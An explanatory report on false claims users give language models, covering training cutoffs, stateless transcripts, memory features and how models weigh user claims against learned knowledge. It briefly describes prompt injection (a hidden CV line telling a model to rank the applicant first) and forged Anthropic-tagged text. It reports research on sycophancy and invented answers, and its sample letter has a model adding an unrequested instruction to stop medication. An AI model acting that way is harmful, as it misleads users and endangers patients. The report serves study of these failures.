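# False information supplied by users during conversations with language models, including false claims of recent events

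## What a model can know about the present during a conversation

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to follow the text it has received. People use models through chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to ask questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Some of the information they type is false. A user may have misread a headline, may be repeating a rumour, or may have invented an event to test the model or to obtain a convincing document. The model may accept the false statement and build the rest of the conversation on it. It may also reject true news because the news is later than anything in its training data. Both errors arise because a model has few ways of learning about the present.

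### Training and the training cutoff

Developers train a model on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. What the model can state from this training alone is its learned knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification page for one of its Claude models, gives a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. The model's training data therefore included little or nothing from at least the last two months before its release. Anthropic promises to keep the model in service until September 2027 or later, when the gap between its cutoff and the present will exceed a year.

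Developers could keep training a released model on new text. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), they rarely do so on a large scale, because large models are expensive to update and new training can damage what a model learned earlier.

The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered before the press reported the events, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They put the questions to a range of models, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find when the scores dropped. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, and then its scores fell quickly. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events.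 It had only patchy knowledge of news from the nearly two years before its final cutoff.

A model can give the wrong date when asked for its own cutoff. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the tests indicated, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years too early. Developers' stated cutoffs can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats a model's release date as the only strict limit on how recent its knowledge can be, but that limit no longer holds if the operator later supplies newer information.

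Answers can also contain old information with no sign of its age. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, the model's answer relied on older and less protective American standards. The answer left out that the European Union had adopted this value as a limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's probable cutoff, and it included no caveat that its information might be out of date.

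### The transcript

Anything newer than the model's training data has to reach it through the transcript, which is the full text that the service gives the model for each reply. The transcript includes instructions, earlier messages, pasted documents and search results. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the service supplies the transcript again each time. The context window is the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for every current Claude model, enough for several long novels, so a false sentence from the start of an ordinary conversation will usually still be in the transcript at the end.

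The transcript normally opens with a system prompt, instructions that the service's operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reproduces the prompt of 9 November for that model, includes a slot for the current date and gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. The prompt also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with American export controls and restored it on 1 July. It states that the model knows of these events only from that notice.

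The notice is true, but the model can no more check it than it can check news a user has invented. Both are text in the transcript, and they differ in where they appear and in how much weight the operator tells the model to give them. Anthropic instructs the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify without a search. In a passage on mental health, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the prompt for another model, states more generally that the model's understanding of a situation depends on what the user tells it, which it cannot verify. These instructions describe what Anthropic wants, not how the models behave, and Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published versions apply only to some chats, with web search turned off.

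The usual remedy for an old training cutoff is retrieval, which means searching the web or an archive and adding the results to the transcript. However, a model may fail to notice that a question depends on recent events and so not search. A search can also return incomplete results or a false article.

### False information from the user's side

This report covers false information that users type, paste or upload during a conversation, whether by mistake or on purpose.

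A model can also produce falsehoods without help from a user. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* calls this "hallucinating" and gives the example of quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. The two problems often occur together, since a model that has accepted a user's false claim may invent details that support it. But the errors have different origins, and different people are best placed to correct them.

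The other problem is the hidden command, usually called prompt injection. For instance, a job applicant might add a line in white type to a CV, telling any model that reads it to rank the applicant first. Such a command aims to change the model's task, whereas a false statement changes only the information the model uses to carry out the task. The two can overlap. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 warns that users can add tagged text to their own messages and present it as coming from Anthropic, which is a false statement about who is speaking and often a command as well.

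### Routes of entry

The simplest way for a user to introduce a claim about recent events is to state it directly. For example, a user writes, "The central bank cut its interest rate this morning," and then asks what this means for a mortgage. The claim is in its own sentence, so the model can question it before discussing the mortgage.

A presupposition is something that a question takes for granted without asserting it. "Why did the central bank cut its rate this morning?" presupposes that the bank cut its rate and asks only for the reason. People usually accept a speaker's presupposition without comment so that the conversation can go on. This is called accommodation, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of it in 1979. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) cites Lewis in defence of models that answer on the basis of a user's unsupported premise, on the grounds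 that this is cooperative in ordinary conversation and that nobody in the study's main experiment had told the models to reject such premises. The defence is reasonable, but it is weaker when the speaker wants a factual answer and would welcome a correction.

Presuppositions also vary in strength. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, with queries about each at five levels. The first level is a neutral question. At the second, the user hints at a tentative belief in the claim, and at the third, the user treats it as established and usually refers to evidence for it. At the fourth, the user requests an article or report supporting the claim, and at the fifth, the user demands one with citations. At these last two levels, the user is asking for a piece of writing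 rather than whether the claim is true, so a correction would interrupt the task.

Some direct evidence suggests that the wording matters apart from the content. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and presented each falsehood in five framings, keeping the question the same. Minerva-7B answered wrongly 18 times out of 25 when the question presupposed the falsehood, and 11 times out of 100 across the other four framings. It made no errors on 20 control questions with true premises. The difference between framings is large, but it comes from one small model and a short list of facts.

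The remaining route is a document the user supplies. For example, a user pastes in a news article about the rate cut, with a headline, a date and a statement from the bank's governor, and asks for a summary. The user may have written the article, or may have found it online and believed it. Either way, the claim now has the form of evidence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that genuine and invented news about events after the training cutoff look alike to a model.

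### Kinds of claim

How much a model's learned knowledge can help it assess a user's claim depends on the topic. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes this knowledge as solid on common, well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

Some claims contradict what the model learned. For example, troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the American market in 2000 after causing liver failure in some patients. If a user says that American doctors still prescribe it, the transcript contradicts the model's learned knowledge, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The model has knowledge to check the claim against, though it may not use it.

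Other claims concern something obscure or nonexistent, about which the model has no information. This absence is weak evidence that a claim is false, because training data cover rare subjects poorly and may contain no more about a real small manufacturer than about an imaginary one. The safe response is to admit the lack of information, but models do not always do so. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions built on false premises, such as questions about the properties of things that do not exist. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of them and declined to answer the rest. It declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions that did have answers, so it drew some distinction between the two sets. Other small models did better, including a Llama model that invented answers at a rate 56 percentage points lower in the same test.

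A post-cutoff claim is a statement, true or false, about something said to have happened after the training cutoff. Learned knowledge can make such a claim more or less plausible, since some kinds of event are common and others are nearly impossible, but it cannot show whether the event took place. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) likewise separated post-cutoff facts, where the model has no earlier belief to overcome, from plausible false statements and facts that contradict strong world knowledge when they assembled some ten thousand false facts for an experiment.

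In practice the kinds overlap. A model with patchy knowledge of the last two years of its training data may not recognize a well-reported event from that period. A model that misjudges its own cutoff may also place a recent event before the cutoff, and treat its lack of information about the event as evidence that it didn't happen.

### The drug-withdrawal example

The following invented case is the example throughout. A user who works at a medical practice writes that the manufacturer of a drug called Tarvolex withdrew it yesterday because it was causing liver injury. The user asks for a letter to the patients who take it, but no such drug exists.

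The example combines a nonexistent drug with an event after the training cutoff. A model might have no record of the drug's name, but the same would be true of a real drug that regulators approved after the cutoff. The story itself is plausible, as the history of troglitazone shows. The user states the claim as fact and then requests a letter that assumes it is true, much like the writing requests that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested.

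A compliant reply might contain this letter:

> Dear patient,
>
> Yesterday the manufacturer of Tarvolex withdrew the medicine because it can cause liver injury. Please stop taking it today and call the practice to arrange a blood test. We are sorry for the worry this may cause.

A reply that attributes the claim to the user might read as follows:

> I have no record of a medicine called Tarvolex, and I cannot check something that happened yesterday. This draft relies on what you have told me, so please confirm the withdrawal with the regulator or the manufacturer before sending it.
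>
> Dear patient,
>
> According to [official notice and date], the manufacturer of Tarvolex has withdrawn the medicine because of reports of liver injury. [Add the notice's advice on whether to stop treatment.]

Both replies do what the user asked. The compliant letter presents one person's message as a statement by the practice, and it adds an instruction to stop treatment that the user never supplied. Stopping some medicines suddenly is itself dangerous. The attributing reply attributes the claim to the user and leaves a blank where the evidence should go. If the news were true, this caution would require the user to make a telephone call and delay the patients slightly. The model also cannot know that no withdrawal took place, so a flat denial would be no better founded than the compliant letter.

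Models sometimes name the source of a claim without being specially trained to. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a labelled block of the system prompt and found that the unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, almost always mentioned the prompt as its source when it went along with one. That setting is more favourable than the medical practice's, because a labelled block is easier to point to than a remark in a user's message. The researchers also counted mentions in the model's written reasoning, which would not appear in the letter that the patients receive.

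## Why a model without memory depends on the transcript

A language model computes each reply separately, although the chat service displays the conversation as one continuous exchange. Developers call the model stateless because each reply depends only on its fixed parameters and the transcript sent with the request. If a user's first message says that a drug has been withdrawn from the market, the model has that information at the tenth message only because the service has included the first message in all ten requests.

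### How a service produces each reply

When the user presses "send", the application assembles the transcript from the system prompt, the earlier messages and replies, and the new message. The model processes this text and generates a reply. The application shows the reply to the user and adds it to the end of the transcript. When the user writes again, the model receives everything from the beginning, including its own last reply.

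In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI calls each request for text "independent and stateless" and explains that a programmer can continue a conversation by adding the model's previous output to the next request. Requests to Claude work the same way, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so the programmer normally sends the full conversation history each time.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI returns this reasoning in encrypted form, and an application can send it back for some models to use in later turns. But the model produced that reasoning from the same transcript, so it adds no evidence about whether the user's claim is true.

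### The withdrawal claim over three turns

In the Tarvolex example, the user's first message reports the withdrawal and requests a letter to patients. Suppose the model complies with a letter telling patients to stop taking the medicine today. The user then asks for a waiting-room notice, which the model bases on the letter, and next asks what the receptionist should tell patients who call. Each request and reply is added to the transcript.

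| Request | New text in the transcript | Passages reporting the withdrawal | Passages telling patients to stop treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The user's claim and the request for a letter | 1 | 0 |
| Second | The letter and the request for a notice | 2 | 1 |
| Third | The notice and the question about telephone calls | 3 | 2 |

By the third request, three passages in the transcript report the withdrawal, two of them written by the model. All three come from one sentence the user typed. The instruction to stop treatment appears only in the model's replies, but the model may now repeat it to the receptionist as settled advice.

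The next request also includes any caution from an earlier reply. If the first reply had been the one that attributed the claim to the user, the second request would have included its statement that the model had no record of Tarvolex and could not check the news. That statement would have given the model a reason to keep the notice conditional, though the model might still have dropped the caution.

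Deleting the user's first message would not remove the claim, because the letter repeats it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a study of how to delete information from assistants, gives an example with OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano. A reader could still infer the user's location from later messages even after the first two messages about it were deleted.

### What the model cannot check

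The model's training included nothing about yesterday, so it can compare the withdrawal claim only with the rest of the transcript. The transcript contains only the user's messages and the model's replies, unless the application adds a search result or another outside document. A person at the medical practice could look at the regulator's website or ask a colleague, but the model can do something similar only if the application provides a tool for it.

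The model also cannot verify who is speaking. The application labels each message with a role, such as "user" or "system", which shows the channel the text came through but not whether the person typing is a doctor, a receptionist or a patient at an unattended computer. If a user writes "I am the practice's pharmacist", that is another unverified statement in the transcript. The model cannot confirm that the earlier turns are unaltered either, since the application supplies them as text and, as Anthropic notes, they need not have come from Claude.

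### Stored and cached conversations

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store conversations on their own servers, so an application needs to send only the new message. Google stores exchanges by default, according to *Interactions API*, the documentation for its main programming interface to Gemini. It keeps them for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default and lets programmers create conversation records that last longer. Anthropic is testing storage that expires five minutes after the last request.

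These arrangements change where the transcript is stored, but the model still depends on it. In Google's version, the application sends an identifier for the previous exchange, and the server uses it to fetch the history. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text as input to each new reply. A server may hold an exact record of what the user said about Tarvolex, but that record doesn't show whether the user was right about what happened to the drug.

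Caching doesn't give the model independent knowledge either. A cache stores the results of the model's earlier processing of a text so that the computer doesn't have to repeat the work. Those results come entirely from the text, so any falsehood in it remains.

Server storage can also preserve a user's claim without the instruction meant to guard against it. Google's stored history includes the messages and replies but not the system instruction, which the programmer must send again with each request. If an operator instructs the model to treat unverified news with caution, but the application omits that instruction from the third request, the model receives the Tarvolex claim without it.

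### What ends with the session

Statelessness also limits the damage from a false claim, because the conversation does not change the model's parameters. A colleague who asks the same model about Tarvolex a minute later gets a reply computed without the claim. The user ordinarily does too after starting a new session, which can make an error easier to correct because the replies built on it are gone. The claim remains in the original transcript, so participants in a group chat or people who open a shared link may still encounter it.

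The first of two main exceptions is later training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use conversations and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, and it requires explicit consent before training on data that programmers send. A false claim could enter a later model's training data after the conversation, but it would be a tiny part of a very large body of text.

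The second exception, which can take effect in the user's next conversation, is a memory feature.

### How memory features carry claims forward

A memory feature selects information from one session and supplies it in later ones. The model itself remains stateless. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest design, in which the application stores a set of short written notes, M, and places all of them before the user's new question, q. The model then receives

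p = [M ‖ q]

where the two bars mean that one piece of text follows the other. A new session can therefore begin with a claim that nobody has typed in that session.

OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT recorded information mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the newer system, in which a background process goes through past chats and compiles a picture of the user without such a request. The company developed it partly to address outdated or incorrect memories. For example, the system can change a note that a user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there in July 2026. This corrects the note after a completed trip, but the system might also record a trip as completed if the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT.

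Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved, which Claude can take into account in the next conversation. Claude could store a false claim about a deadline in the same way. Memory is on by default for individual accounts. It leaves out sensitive personal topics, such as the user's health, unless the user chooses to include them, but a claim by someone at a medical practice that a drug has been withdrawn could be saved as an ordinary work detail. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations and could retrieve a false claim from them.

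Google has a similar feature for Gemini. In its announcement of the Canadian launch, Google said that Gemini remembers key details from past chats and that the setting is on by default.

Suppose one of these services stores the note "Tarvolex withdrawn because of liver injury". A month later, the user asks in a new session for a leaflet about the practice's medicines. The model receives the note without the original message, and perhaps without any sign that it could not verify the news at the time. The user may no longer remember mentioning it. ChatGPT can list sources below a reply that uses remembered information, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

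### What memory systems store

Compressing a conversation into notes can preserve a mistake and lose its correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recalling Too Well*, using 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, then asked a model the underlying question under several conditions. In one, the model received the whole conversation, and in others, only the notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had made from it.

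They mainly measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy. They took the questions a model answered correctly with no earlier conversation and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
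| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The science results are closer to the case of false news than the moral dilemmas are, and they show a much smaller increase, of two or three percentage points. That increase was measured on questions GPT-5.2 could already answer, however. On science questions where the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, the stored notes led it to the correct answer about 40% of the time. Notes seem to have much more influence when the model hasn't learned the right answer, and it has no learned answer at all for a claim about events after its training cutoff. The comparison is imperfect because a model may accept a correct statement more readily than a false one.

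Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way the systems extract notes, which keeps the user's statements and discards the assistant's replies. With Mem0, the rates on the moral dilemmas were nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism and admitted the error. If the same pattern applied to Tarvolex, the model's statement that it had no record of the drug would do little to prevent a false note, but a retraction by the user would help a great deal.

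The researchers also replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary that kept both speakers' contributions. Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The result supports their explanation, although their summaries could not reconcile new information with old and might deteriorate over a long series of conversations. In another trial, they relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would record them. This also reduced sycophancy, but the system often stored the misconception and its correction as a single, self-contradictory opinion held by the user.

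Assistants' own mistakes can enter the notes as well. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used long simulated conversations in which the assistant sometimes mentioned a false detail about the user that the user did not confirm. In one, the assistant recalls that friends named Linda and Mark supported the user. The user thanks the assistant and names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. On the shorter of two sets of conversations, five systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these false details and stored the rest. Memobase ignored the most but captured only 15% of the true information it should have kept, while MemOS ignored the fewest and captured 74%. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

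The user asked for a letter, and the model added the instruction to stop taking Tarvolex. The user never objected to that line. A memory system might record the instruction as the practice's decision.

### How stored errors affect later answers

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 notes about a user, followed by a factual question whose answer should not have depended on the user's beliefs. A second model graded the replies. The median failure rate was 97%, but the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective, so the figure does not estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. They found such combinations for nearly every model they tried. In a separate test, also made up of selected cases, notes on one subject distorted the median model's answer on an unrelated one 53% of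 the time.

False information has the strongest effect when a model can rely only on stored notes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, studied teams of six AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents read invented information and wrote claims to a shared memory, and another copy of the model then answered questions from that memory alone. When the memory contained a false claim that no other entry disputed, the answering model asserted it in 97% to 99% of tests. This held for three small open models and for Claude Opus 5. The facts were fictional, so no model could check them against its training, and the answering model had no other source. An assistant without search is in much the same position when its memory contains a claim about a recent event.

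Li and colleagues also found that repetition could make a claim look better supported. When an agent read a claim in the shared memory, reworded it and wrote it back, the claim seemed to have a second source. Mem0 merged many of these duplicates, but this hardly changed how often the memory contained a false belief. The Tarvolex letter and notice are restatements of the same kind, and a memory system that processed the whole conversation could collect all three versions.

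*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that build towers of blocks. One agent had written in its notes that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from the notes, the agent built significantly taller towers. The error was the agent's own and did not come from a user, but the result shows that a mistaken belief in an agent's notes can impair its later performance and that deleting it can reverse the damage.

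### Correcting and deleting stored claims

An agent does not always correct its notes when it sees new evidence. *KEEPER* (2026) reports an episode in which an agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next notes corrected the room but kept the error about the pot, which remained through several more updates despite repeated observations. The researchers selected this episode as an illustration, so it does not show how common the failure is.

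Chen and colleagues found that, on their shorter conversations, memory systems correctly made between 5% and 62% of the updates that new information required. Many of the failures happened because the system had never stored the original fact, so these rates don't measure how often a false note survives a correction. But they suggest that a user who writes "I was wrong about Tarvolex" should check that the note has changed.

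Deleting a conversation may not remove the memories saved from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory to delete the memory, the chat in which they first shared the information, and any other source that contains it. Its "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but leaves the original source in place. Anthropic also keeps memory notes after the user deletes the conversation they came from, although users can edit or delete each note separately. An older version of Claude's memory, still available on Enterprise plans, drops information from deleted conversations.

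Users can avoid creating notes by using ChatGPT's temporary chats or Claude's incognito chats, which do not add to memory. A temporary chat may still draw on existing memories unless the user selects the unpersonalized option before it starts. If the user later saves the chat, ChatGPT may use its contents in future conversations.

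## How a supplied claim is weighed against what the model learned

A claim in the transcript can disagree with what a model learned in training. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) illustrates such a knowledge conflict with the baseball player Juan Soto. A model whose training data end in 2024 might say that Soto plays for the San Diego Padres, while an article in the transcript reports that he joined the New York Mets in 2025. The article is correct, and the model should follow it. But a hoax article placing Soto at the Chicago White Sox would create the same kind of conflict, and nothing in the model's training could show which article was true.

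### Why following the transcript is useful

Many requests depend on information that only the user has. A model that always preferred its learned knowledge could not summarise this morning's meeting or explain a new law. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, note that users often supply facts newer than the training cutoff, and they argue that the right balance between supplied information and learned knowledge depends on the task. Copying a sentence out of a passage requires no learned knowledge, while reviewing recent research requires both the new papers and the background the model learned in training.

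*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that relied on this ability. They tested whether talking to a model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories about an event only days old. The first ran in July 2024, after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and the second in September 2025, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both events were later than the training data of the Google models used, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5.

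The researchers therefore compiled a fact base from news reports and placed it in the system prompt. It listed confirmed facts, rumours that investigators or reporters had refuted, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the first experiment, the model had no other information about the event. In the second, it could also search the web to verify facts.

In both experiments, participants who suspected a conspiracy became less confident in their own theory. Their confidence ratings ended about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than those of similar participants who had debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. After the Trump shooting, when little was known about the gunman, the model argued less from evidence and urged caution more often than in earlier conversations about long-established theories.

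In 37 of the September conversations, Gemini Pro 2.5 denied that the killing had happened, although the fact base in its instructions described it. Three of the participants in these conversations had already failed a check for automated respondents. The researchers kept the other 34, about 3% of the people assigned to this kind of conversation, and found that leaving them out hardly changed the results.

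In the July experiment, the model could not check the account it was arguing from. The account was sound because the researchers had taken it from reputable reporting, but a careless or dishonest operator could have supplied a false one in the same way.

### What a rational listener would do

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a report should change a listener's belief. Let E stand for "the event happened" and R for "the user reports it". In its odds form, the rule is

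P(E | R) / P(not E | R) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(R | E) / P(R | not E)]

where P means probability and the upright bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the event happened once the listener has heard the report. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often users make the report when it is true than when it is false.

To illustrate Bayes' rule with invented numbers, suppose a surprising event, such as the withdrawal of a common medicine, has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Users report it 20% of the time when it has happened and 0.1% of the time when it has not. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, so a report raises the odds to 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

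If hoaxers and people testing the model raise the rate of false reports to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the odds become 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. The probability falls because the speakers are less reliable, even though the event's prior probability and the user's sentence are the same as before.

Counting reports in 100,000 hypothetical conversations, each about a different medicine, gives the same result. In 1,000 of them the medicine really has been withdrawn, and 200 users report it. The other 99,000 conversations produce 99 false reports at the lower rate and 9,900 at the higher one. The chance that a given report is one of the 200 true ones depends mostly on the number of false reports.

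The model cannot observe how reliable the user is, so it would have to average over the kinds of user it might have. Even a few unreliable users make a large difference. If one user in a hundred made false reports at the 10% rate and the rest at the 0.1% rate, the average rate would be about 0.2%, and the probability of the event after a report would fall from 67% to about 50%.

The claim's prior probability also matters. If a model has learned Soto's birthplace from many consistent sources, the probability that a different birthplace is correct might be 1 in 100,000. A report with a likelihood ratio of 200 would raise that only to about 1 in 500. A rational listener would therefore reject many claims that contradict well-established facts but still take reports of recent events seriously.

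Repetition should count only when it adds new evidence. In the Tarvolex example, the model would have written the letter and the notice whether or not the user's claim was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A listener who mistook them for two more independent reports, each with a ratio of 200, would raise the probability from 67% to more than 99.99%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calculates the correct belief when the reliability of sources is uncertain. The calculation counts only distinct pieces of original evidence and treats several reports from one source as related, because they all depend on whether that source is reliable.

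Bayesian updating can do worse than simply believing the latest report when it has no information about which sources are reliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a simulation, with no language model involved, in which several methods inferred a current value from contradictory reports. When every report had the same reliability rating, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 out of 100, and believing the latest report scored 73.5. When the ratings reflected how trustworthy each source was, Bayesian updating scored 100, and believing the latest report scored 74.3.

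### Whether models take reliability into account

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked for its answer again. The figure ranged from one third to three times the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from published ratings.

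Over nearly 670,000 trials, the amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of comparisons. Newer and larger models were better at accepting accurate figures and rejecting inaccurate ones, but no better at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5, the newest model tested, kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when given a false figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

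A model might reasonably discount a site's name when it has only the user's word that the site gave the figure. The researchers checked this with two smaller OpenAI models. The findings were similar when they told the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution and when they presented the figure as a search result.

Part of the difficulty is that models only partly apply the judgements they can make about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering again, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. How far the models then changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the published ones. In the main experiment, models also made the best use of outside information on subjects where their first answers were already accurate. This is discouraging for news after the training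 cutoff, about which a model knows least.

A user's wording can indicate how reliable a claim is, and it affects whether models accept the claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 3,462 false facts, each worded in 19 ways. They counted a falsehood as accepted only if the model affirmed it and also denied the true fact. Some of the differences were sensible, with models less likely to accept a claim if the user said a brother believed it or qualified it with "might", and more likely to accept it if the user cited an authority.

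Other differences have no such justification. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone adults use with small children were among the most persuasive forms, though neither adds any evidence. Even an appeal to authority is weak evidence when the model cannot consult the authority, because a user can type "according to the regulator" whether or not the regulator said anything. Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions were generally harder to persuade.

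### How often the supplied claim prevails

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models follow a supplied passage or what they learned in training. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with incorrect ones, and the models kept their learned answers about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the passages, since a passage with one changed name still contains details that fit the original name.

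Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. When one false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures overstate how often the sentence changed a correct answer to a false one, because without it Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%.

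Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the false claim less often when they had already answered in an earlier turn and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source. Claude's switching rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, while Gemini's stayed at 96.0%. Claude switched in 95.3% of cases on the most obscure subjects and 71.7% on the best known. The direction of this difference fits Bayes' rule, since a model should be more confident about facts that appeared often in its training data.

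Instructions had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the supplied document, all of them gave the false answer every time. When the prompt instead told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 7.6% for Claude, 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 11.8% for Gemini. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still gave the false answer 50.6% and 70.8% of the time. The commercial models therefore seem to have accepted the false sentence almost every time in the first test largely because they treated it as material for the answer. Telling a model to use what it learned in training can correct this for an old film, but not for an event after the training cutoff, about which the model has learned nothing.

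The plausibility of a false claim also affects how much it influences a model's answer. Sun and colleagues told models to answer from their own knowledge and added a passage that either agreed or disagreed with it. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

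A rational listener would also give a plausible claim more weight, but GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage. The questions came from collections where more than one answer has real support, so the lower scores show that GPT-5.2 abandoned its earlier answer, but not necessarily that it adopted a false one. Invented news events are usually plausible too, so a model can seldom reject them as implausible.

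### The WikiRecentChanges experiments

Wallat and colleagues built a dataset, WikiRecentChanges, to compare recently changed facts with facts that do not change. They started from the December 2025 contents of Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The changed facts, such as a player's team or the holder of an office, each had a date in 2025 attached. The stable facts included birthplaces, parents and native languages. The dataset has nearly 2,400 facts of each kind, and more than a third of the changed ones are sports transfers.

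For each fact, a language model invented a plausible false answer and wrote a three- or four-sentence paragraph presenting it as true. Another paragraph, based on the Wikipedia page, gave the correct answer in a similar style. For example, one false paragraph described Soto's arrival at the Padres after "a blockbuster trade in early 2025" and its effect on the team's hopes for the season. In a check of 50 paragraphs of each type, all supported the intended answer.

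The researchers tested eight open models, six of which write out reasoning before they answer. All had training cutoffs before 2025 except Phi-4-mini, whose cutoff was March 2025. The prompt instructed the models to evaluate whether the paragraph deserved trust and not to use it just because it was there.

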